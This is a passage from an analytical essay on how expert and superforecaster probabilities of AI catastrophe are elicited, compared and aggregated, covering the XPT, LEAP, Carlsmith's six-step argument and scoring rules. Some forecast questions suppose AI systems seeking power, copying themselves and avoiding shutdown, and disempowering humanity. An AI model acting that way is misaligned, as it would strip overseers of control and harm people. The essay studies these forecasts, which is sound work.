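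That leaves personal judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, with almost no quantitative models. They add that wording the question differently might have produced different numbers.

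The last resort is a track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it fails. Two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Detecting the difference reliably would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

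Those totals assume that the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and comparing them by Brier score would take about 80,000 questions, still more than 400 times as many as the XPT included.

The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for underestimating a risk, so a forecaster who says 0% for an event that happens can never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters will answer towards the top of their range. Strictly, the best answer is the mean of the range, so someone torn equally between one in a million and 1% should say about 0.5%. The mean is also the right number for weighing costs against benefits, so reporting it is not a distortion if the forecast is used to make a decision.

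A better reason they give to expect inflated estimates is that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. But they deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict AI must justify the estimate. That argument assigns the burden of proof but doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Both XPT groups underestimated AI progress, so the estimates could also be too low.

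Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that these probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They added that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, including whether they raise or lower the risk. Limiting who can build powerful AI, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe or, as they believe, increase it. They prefer measures that help at any level of risk, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

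### The criticism of September 2026

The dispute reached a wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, posted on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people would take this for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that combining baseless numbers produces a number that is also baseless.

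Shendruk is right only if the answers contain no information at all, since averaging can help when each contains a little.

The coverage also showed how easily the event and deadline behind such numbers get blurred. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk at one point gives the deadline as 2030. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) lists an earlier estimate of about 80% from Hubinger among other people's estimates. That estimate was for existential risk from AI in general, which is broader than extinction within ten years, so one person could consistently hold both views.

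Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a forecast of the probability of AI catastrophe is for. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped the company foresee laptops and game consoles. By the same reasoning, a government that knew this probability was 5% would still not know what to guard against.

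### A figure that nobody holds

When respondents form two groups, the combined figure may match nobody's opinion. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. The mean is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. If everyone gave their group's figure, the median would be that of the larger group, and in a panel with one extra sceptic, one person switching groups would move it from 0.12% to 20%.

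A pooled probability that no expert holds is a poor description of what the camps believe, even though it can be the right number to act on, like the 5% in the earlier example of a safeguard against a $1 billion disaster. Someone who sees only the pooled figure might assume the experts hold moderate views, when both camps could think a plan suited to a 1.7% risk is wrong.

### Deciding without a number

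Decision makers always act on some probability, even if they never state it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that a government counts as a $100 trillion loss. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe exceeds $10 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion), or 0.02%. A government that rejects it acts as if the chance were lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody knows whether the precaution would halve the risk or raise it. If so, no estimate of the original risk can settle whether to take the precaution. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the risk starts at 2% or 30%, but the size of the reduction is as much a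 guess as either starting figure.

Aryeh Englander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the comments of their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make catastrophe more likely. Another reader pointed out in their favour that astronomers can state an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI exists only because people build it, and making it reliable is part of building it. A bare probability of AI catastrophe therefore doesn't specify which precautions it assumes.

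Some rules for choosing policies don't require an exact probability. According to an analysis in Lawfare, many scholars of regulation accept that governments facing a nontrivial risk of catastrophe may choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But someone still has to judge which risks are nontrivial. Otherwise, the rule would also require defences against an alien invasion.

Avoiding numbers can also hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her personal estimate of 15% as techno-optimistic. They say this is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which implies about 0.015%. They meant to show that people interpret the same number very differently, but without the numbers, nobody would have noticed that the two sides were using one word for risks a thousandfold apart. A rough figure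 published with its spread and reasons gives critics something definite to dispute.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use of probability in principle, but they object to governments relying on such beliefs to impose costly restrictions. They also accept forecasting as an academic activity and for private decisions, praise the XPT's transparency, and think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy if the questions are unambiguous.

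People who give numbers also express doubts about them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in an interview that Harford quotes, but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Wright quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he has never known how to put an exact number on the risk.

### Splitting the catastrophe into steps

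One alternative is to ask about each step towards a catastrophe and publish the answers separately. Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that seek power has six steps, and the first four gave the 13.5% described earlier. The last two are that the systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

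Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review the argument, and Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The published spreadsheet numbers the reviewers with AI expertise up to at least 10 and those without up to at least 8. The reviewers first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The medians come from everyone's last forecasts in May 2023.

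| Step, by 2070, assuming the earlier steps | Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do severe damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
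| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| All six steps, asked directly | not asked separately | 1% |

The superforecasters rated the first three steps together as twice as likely as Carlsmith did, and the last three as about 49 times less likely. Comparing only the overall figures, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, would hide this and make the superforecasters look more sceptical throughout. The largest difference is on disempowerment, by a factor of eight. They also differ by a factor of 2.4 on the last step, which Carlsmith regards as mostly a question of ethics, so correcting a respondent's single figure for "bias" would treat a moral disagreement as a forecasting error.

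Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and their record on long-range questions unproven. An XPT participant disputed in a comment that the superforecasters had engaged deeply with the arguments, and reported that at least one subgroup had barely argued at all.

Some of the numbers were also less definite than they looked. The first version of the spreadsheet recorded 0.01% for several answers by one reviewer. Carlsmith thought the reviewer's text supported entries such as "Less than .5%" or no answer at all, and changed the figures.

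### Why multiplying steps can understate the risk

Good Judgment asked the reviewers about a common objection, sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, which holds that long chains of steps bias the answer downwards. One reason is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If six steps should each get 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious respondent who gives each step 80% ends up with 26%.

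People may also forget that each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous, where each step has a 90% chance, or safe, where each has a 30% chance. Each step is 60% likely on its own, and multiplying six of these probabilities gives 4.7%. The correct probability is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or 27%. Each step that occurs is evidence that the world is dangerous, so the probabilities should rise along the chain: 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%.

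The superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% differ in the direction this objection predicts, as did the two kinds of answer in Bates's survey. But multiplying medians can create such a gap even when every respondent is consistent. If three people estimate the probabilities of two steps as 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, and 10% and 10%, their individual products are 5%, 5% and 1%, with a median of 5%. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%.

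The form of the question also mattered. The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from it by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The later date and broader event explain some of the gap between this figure and 1%, but how much is unclear.

A simpler approach is to ask experts for probabilities under different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A reader who expects rapid progress can use the 1% figure.

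### Expert judgement inside a risk model

Pathway models go further by tracing how a particular harm would come about and estimating each part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It focuses on AI-enabled attacks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control.

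One method they describe, which a team led by Malcolm Murray proposed in 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts choose representative scenarios, such as a type of attacker using a given method against a given target.
2. They divide each scenario into the number of attempts, the chance of completing the chain of steps, and the harm if the attack succeeds.
3. They set starting values from historical data.
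4. Experts estimate how much an AI system with a given score on a relevant test would change each value.
5. Analysts fit a probability distribution to the experts' estimates and draw from it repeatedly, which gives a range for the expected yearly damage.

Experts thus answer narrow questions about parts of a scenario, and some of those parts can be tested. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI system helps recruited participants with a task, then score an expert's prediction of the result. An organiser could use the methods described earlier to correct individual experts on such steps. Carlsmith's disempowerment step, where the disagreement was greatest, has no comparable test.

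Jackson and colleagues report several unsolved problems. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships may add more uncertainty than it removes. Models also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so their totals may be lower bounds, which makes them poorly suited to showing that a system is safe.

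Participants at the workshop wanted experts who understand both AI and the relevant danger, but such people are scarce. They were unsure whether superforecasters could judge highly technical steps. Some were interested in simulating experts with language models, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this would mean using AI systems to assess the risks of similar systems.

Analysts can't check the models' totals against past catastrophes either, because there have been none. They can instead vary each input to see how much the result changes, or test individual parts. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the same precaution first, which may be enough for a government deciding where to spend its money.

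## Is the disagreement bias, noise or different information?

Whether an organiser should correct individual respondents depends mostly on why their answers differ. Correction helps when it removes bias or noise, but it loses knowledge when it removes differences that come from respondents having different information.

Respondents can also interpret the same evidence differently because they hold different worldviews, meaning general assumptions about things such as how quickly the world usually changes. These assumptions act like different priors. An organiser who "corrects" them favours one worldview without arguing for it.

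Each source of spread should leave its own traces in the answers:

| Source | What the answers would look like | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same person answers differently a few weeks later, with no news in between | Helps, though averaging already removes much of it |
| Bias | Answers move with the wording or format, or one person is too high on every topic | Helps, if the organiser knows its size and direction |
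| Different evidence | Answers move closer once people tell each other what they know | Discards knowledge |
| Different worldviews | Answers stay apart after discussion, but each person's answers fit together | Favours one worldview |

The BIN model uses outcomes to separate bias, noise and information. For AI catastrophe, the evidence has to be indirect. Bias is especially hard to tell from a worldview, because both are stable and persist after discussion.

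### Wording and answer format

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how a survey words its questions. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition of advanced AI can shift its estimated arrival date by 10 to 15 years. The median in the survey by Grace and colleagues moved by a similar amount, 13 years, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

Changing the definition matters even more. In the 2023 round, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Some gap is reasonable, because Sarma and colleagues read the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher could also think that a few occupations will resist automation for decades. But 69 years is a long time to automate all labour with machines that can already do every task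 better than people, so part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

These results concern dates. The most striking result on probabilities comes from the public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median probabilities by 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of everyday and rare events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is about 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

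The follow-up changed both the format and the list of examples, so it is unclear which change affected the answers. Some commenters under the institute's announcement thought the rare examples pulled the answers down, while others thought people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with elections. One commenter proposed giving one group the rare events as percentages and another group a list of more common events as odds, which would help separate the two explanations.

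The high percentages may be biased upward. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, while "1 in X" lets that person give the lower probability they meant. The odds would then be closer to people's real views. But it is just as possible that the odds are biased and the percentages are closer, and there is no outcome to check either against.

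The institute did not repeat the comparison with specialists or superforecasters, and the effect on them is probably much smaller. But if the format shifted the log odds of the XPT's AI specialists by only a quarter as much as it shifted the public's, it would divide the specialists' odds by about 28 and lower their median probability of extinction from 3% to 0.1%.

Very small answers show other signs of imprecision. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an online analysis of the XPT's data, between 3% and 6% of the answers to extinction questions were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave at least two thirds of these. Most zeros were probably shorthand for "too small to bother with" rather than claims that extinction is logically impossible. Among superforecasters who gave a number above zero for AI extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times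 the lowest. Some of that spread is surely noise, since hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

If everyone in a survey sees the same wording, its effect is a bias they all share, and the organiser gains nothing by looking for it in individuals. By assigning wordings at random, the organiser can measure how much the answers differ between them and report the figure for each. Correcting individuals for this effect makes sense only if some respondents react to the wording much more than others.

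### High answers on every risk

In the XPT, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This pattern suggests a personal habit, such as a dislike of writing very small numbers, that leads someone to overstate every rare risk. An organiser could estimate the habit from a participant's answers on the other topics and remove its effect from their answer about AI.

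Suppose a panel's typical answers are 2% for an AI catastrophe, 1% for a pandemic and 1% for a nuclear war. One respondent says 8%, 4% and 4%, so this person's odds are about four times the panel's on every topic. Dividing those odds by four makes the respondent's answers almost the same as the panel's.

But the high answers might all follow from one belief, for example that governments respond badly to new dangers. If the belief is right, the respondent knows something the rest of the panel has missed, and dividing the answers by four discards that information. The risks are also connected. In the ninth wave of LEAP, some experts who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Anyone who believes that should also give high answers for engineered diseases, because they think AI raises that risk.

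The gap between groups of respondents looks different depending on the scale. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, in percentage points. In ratios, the gaps for extinction are nearly the same:

| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
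| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The specialists in the two rows are mostly different people, yet both groups' estimates were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from something more general than who has read the latest AI research. The groups may use small numbers differently. It could equally be that people who choose to specialise in a danger think it is large, or that superforecasters lean more on the historical record whatever the subject.

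Questions about natural risks can help distinguish a tendency to overstate small probabilities from a belief about the world. Asteroid impacts have a known frequency and do not depend on governments or AI. Respondents who rate AI risk high and also put asteroid risk far above the astronomers' figure probably overstate small probabilities in general. If respondents who rate AI risk high estimate asteroid risk accurately, their high answers on AI and disease more likely come from a belief that affects both estimates. The XPT asked about natural causes of extinction, so its data may already allow a rough version of this check.

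### Who answers, and what they have at stake

The people who answer surveys about AI risk are not a random sample of those who could. Nearly half of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts who stay for months of argument about the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Email surveys have a similar problem. The 2022 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 17%.

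Such selection can move a median considerably. If 30% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and are twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, they will make up 46% of the replies and pull the median up towards 10%.

Selection doesn't necessarily make the answers wrong. Epidemiologists worry about epidemics more than dentists do, and the usual explanation is that they know more. In AI, however, people who studied the arguments and found them weak mostly went back to other work, so the panel contains few informed sceptics from the field. The high probabilities given by those who remain could reflect knowledge, or only the departure of people who were unpersuaded.

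Respondents' interests could also bias their estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk argued that people who work on AI safety have a great deal at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The second half of this argument is weaker, because a forecaster whose reputation rests on expecting less change than other people do also has something to protect. Staff at AI companies could have reasons to play the danger down, or to play it up as proof that their products are powerful.

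None of this shows an organiser how much to correct an expert's probability. An interest may push an answer in a known direction, but nobody has measured how far, and a person with a motive to believe something can still be right. Track records don't help either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant differences in accuracy between the XPT's groups on resolved questions.

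Changing the sample would help more than correcting the answers. A commenter under the XPT announcement proposed recruiting a third group, such as university staff and doctoral students in unrelated fields, who would give up about as much as an AI expert does to spend months in debate. If they studied the arguments and their estimates ended up near the specialists', selection would look like a minor problem. The commenter expected these volunteers to be unusually open-minded too, so the group would have to include people who would not normally sign up, which might be achieved by paying them well.

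### Twenty-two people and eight weeks of argument

Few participants in the XPT changed their minds, though discussion should bring people's views closer together if they differ only in what they know. Some participants thought the tournament's format was at fault. One blamed the slow written comments, and another blamed the size of the teams, which had about a dozen members, mostly under anonymous usernames.

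The institute's next study addressed much of that criticism. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven were concerned experts, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

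They estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

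The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. Even this overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so for an outside reason: once GPT-4 came out, officials and ordinary people had begun to take more notice of the danger.

Misunderstanding does not explain the stalemate well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. A commenter found one exception. The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

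Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these will resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

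Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how far the answer to a fairly informative question would move one person's estimate. A concerned participant at 25% might give some event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic at 1% might give a different event the same chance, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it did not. The two estimates would be closest, at 6.2% and 3.4%, only if both events happened, and each participant considers their own event unlikely.

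The two groups generally wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The institute also points out that no single question is likely to settle much of the dispute, because people who expected its answer to bring them into agreement would already disagree less.

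The sceptics' other answers suggest that they do not simply give low probabilities to everything. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

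The agreement over a thousand years may be partly due to the question, which asked people to rate several outcomes separately. Small probabilities for each item on a list can add up to more than a person would give the whole list. Still, the answers are consistent with the two groups disagreeing about how fast power could pass from people to machines. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

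The study therefore suggests that the disagreement comes more from worldviews than from noise or missing evidence, at least for people at the two extremes, but it can't rule out bias. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. They think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted people would signal new evidence, but the result would be the same if people simply followed their peers. If so, eleven concerned experts would provide far fewer than eleven independent judgements.

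An organiser who treated this gap as individual error would have to decide which side was wrong, and the study gives no grounds for choosing.

### How much the pace of AI progress could explain

The camps may disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. The ninth wave of LEAP allows a rough test of this, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts how likely an AI catastrophe would be if progress to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid.

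| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Two people who shared the median expert's view of the danger could therefore answer 1% and 5% for 2050 solely because one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. For 2100, they would answer 2% and 10%. These are close to the XPT's medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for specialists, so disagreement about the speed of progress could in principle explain nearly all of that gap. If it does, correcting either side for bias would be a mistake, and the right response would be to find out how fast AI is improving.

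In practice, few people are certain of either scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists for their probability of a very similar rapid scenario. A quarter said 6.7% or less and a quarter said 20% or more. If everyone treated all other scenarios as slow, those two probabilities would imply chances of 1.3% and 1.8% of a catastrophe by 2050, a ratio of only 1.4.

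Disagreement about AI progress also could not produce the split among the 22 participants by itself. The odds implied by 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 208, while LEAP's answers for 2100 under rapid and slow progress differ by a factor of 5.4. On a log scale, complete disagreement about progress would account for about a third of the gap. The comparison is rough because LEAP's scenarios only run to 2030 and its definition of catastrophe is much broader than existential catastrophe.

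LEAP's experts also disagreed about whether, under rapid progress, smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. More data on AI benchmarks would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how societies respond to warnings.

### The split between and within respondents

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement directly for the economy. Respondents gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts for quantities such as economic growth, both overall and under rapid progress. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and then divided the total variance into parts. One part is each respondent's own uncertainty. A second is disagreement about what a given level of AI progress would do to the economy, and a third is disagreement about how likely each level of progress is. For economists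 and AI experts together, the shares were:

| US forecast | Respondents' own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 73% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 48% | 52% | 0.4% |

Experts disagreed far more about the effects of capable AI than about when it would arrive, and this disagreement grew with the time horizon. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion. The newer result assumes that respondents pictured the same thing when they read each scenario. If some pictured more dramatic "rapid progress" than others, some of the apparent disagreement about effects is disagreement about progress. The researchers also found that 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, were inconsistent between scenarios.

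*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for a wider range of questions about AI. Experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

A respondent's own uncertainty is different from noise. An economist who expects growth of between 1% and 5% is unsure, but may give exactly the same range next month. Disagreement between respondents mixes the effects of bias, noise, evidence and worldview, and separating it from respondents' own uncertainty does not show how much each of these contributes.

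The method also transfers badly to rare events. If respondents give probabilities p with an average of p̄, the total variance of a yes-or-no event is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Suppose half a panel says 20% and the other half 0.12%, like the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The total variance is 0.0905, of which 0.0099, or 11%, comes from differences between respondents. The other 89% counts as each respondent's own uncertainty, although the two halves differ by a factor of 167. The spread in log odds is a better measure of how far apart people are about catastrophe.

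### Asking the same people twice

Organisers could measure noise and format effects without waiting for any outcome by asking the same people the same question twice. LEAP has come close to doing this. Its first wave, in summer 2025, asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. About nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters answered again, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

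Of these forecasts, 74% stayed within one point, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 points. If all of that were noise, split equally between the two occasions, the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The true figure must be lower, because nine months of AI news gave people good reasons to change their minds. The question also wasn't about catastrophe, and a scale of importance has no equivalent of the gap between 1% and 1 in 30 million.

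A better test would use a shorter gap and two formats. The organiser would randomly divide a panel into four groups and ask each for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, then ask again three weeks later among many other questions:

| Group | First answer | Second answer | What its changes reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Percentage | Percentage | Noise |
| B | "1 in X" | "1 in X" | Noise |
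| C | Percentage | "1 in X" | Noise and the format effect |
| D | "1 in X" | Percentage | Noise and the format effect, reversed |

Both formats should come with the same list of examples or with none, so that the test does not repeat the ambiguity of the XPT's public survey. The analyst converts every answer to log odds and takes each person's change from the first answer to the second. In groups A and B, the variance of the changes is twice the variance of the noise in a single answer, because both answers contain noise. The average format effect is half the difference between the mean changes in groups C and D. News that moves everyone equally during the three weeks cancels out of that difference. If the changes in C and D also vary more than those in A and B, some people react to the format more strongly than others, which is when correcting individuals could help.

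LEAP already surveys its panel every month, and its 264 returning experts and superforecasters would be enough for this test. Suppose answers across the panel have a standard deviation of 2 in log odds, as in the earlier examples, and the changes in groups A and B have a standard deviation of 1. The noise variance is then 0.5, an eighth of the total variance of 4, so most of the disagreement would be stable. If the changes had a standard deviation of 2.4, noise would account for almost three quarters of the variance, and the case for plain averaging would be much stronger. With 66 people in each group, the test would estimate the noise variance to within about 12% and could detect a format effect that changed the odds by about 30%.

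Some respondents would remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is. Hiding the question among others helps, and so does asking about a slightly different year or for the probability that no catastrophe happens. A gap of several months would reduce this problem further but give more respondents time to really change their minds.

The test would show which answers are stable, but not whether a stable answer reflects bias or insight, because both would persist if the question were asked again in either format. A respondent who writes 2% one month and 1 in a million the next has not settled on an order of magnitude, and the organiser could give that person less weight without deciding whether the true risk is high or low.

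## How much can so few outcomes reveal about a respondent?

Only outcomes can show whether a respondent's stable answer is too high or too low, and the only outcome so far is that no AI catastrophe has happened. An organiser can learn a little about a respondent from that, and more from their answers to questions on other subjects.

### What a century of survival would show

Suppose an organiser treats the XPT's two median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100, 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, as rival theories. If humanity survives to 2100, the specialists will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%. The likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the superforecasters' theory divided by its probability under the specialists', is 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. An organiser who initially thought the two groups equally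 likely to be right would then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

Likelihood ratios from independent events multiply. To reach 10 to 1, a common standard for strong evidence, the organiser would need about 87 independent centuries without extinction, or ln(10)/ln(1.027). The table gives the same calculation for two other pairs of medians.

| Event by 2100, and the two medians | Ratio if it does not happen | Non-events needed for 10 to 1 | Ratio if it happens |
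|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, 3% and 0.38% | 1.03 | 87 | 7.9 |
| AI catastrophe, 12% and 2.13% | 1.11 | 22 | 5.6 |
| Existential catastrophe, 20% and 0.12% (the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration) | 1.25 | 11 | 167 |

An event would be far more informative than a non-event, but nobody would survive an extinction to score the forecasts. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could in principle check who had expected it.

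Whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters for these forecasts, since the ratio is 1.03 if it does and exactly 1 if it doesn't. One might argue that it shouldn't count, because nobody could observe the alternative. The usual reply is that a prisoner who survives a firing squad still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

A score that only survivors can compute also gives respondents a reason to lie. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a scoring rule for rare disasters such as earthquakes. A forecaster who states probability q scores 1 − q whatever happens, and ln(q), a negative number, is added if the disaster occurs. A forecast of one in a million scores almost 1 in years without an earthquake but loses 13.8 points if one occurs, while a forecast of 10% scores 0.9 and loses only 2.3. Together, the two parts give the honest probability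 the highest average score. After extinction, nobody can apply the ln(q) penalty, so respondents score best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. The Brier score has the same flaw.

Judging people only after a disaster produces the reverse error, as a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows. One forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance about a quantity, while an "extremist" knows the same things but adds 2.5 to every prediction. Across all outcomes, the first misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. When only the highest 5% of outcomes are counted, the first misses by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16, so the extremist looks better. Lerch and colleagues point to the economists who gained a reputation for foresight after the 2008 financial crisis. An organiser who checked respondents' records only on disasters that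 happened would favour habitual alarmists in the same way.

### How many questions a correction needs

On other questions, the simplest bias to measure is a constant shift in log odds. If the events in question each have a probability of about p, and the respondent's slope is already known, then n independent questions measure the shift with a typical error of about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The table shows how many questions bring that error down to 0.5, which is a factor of 1.6 in the odds.

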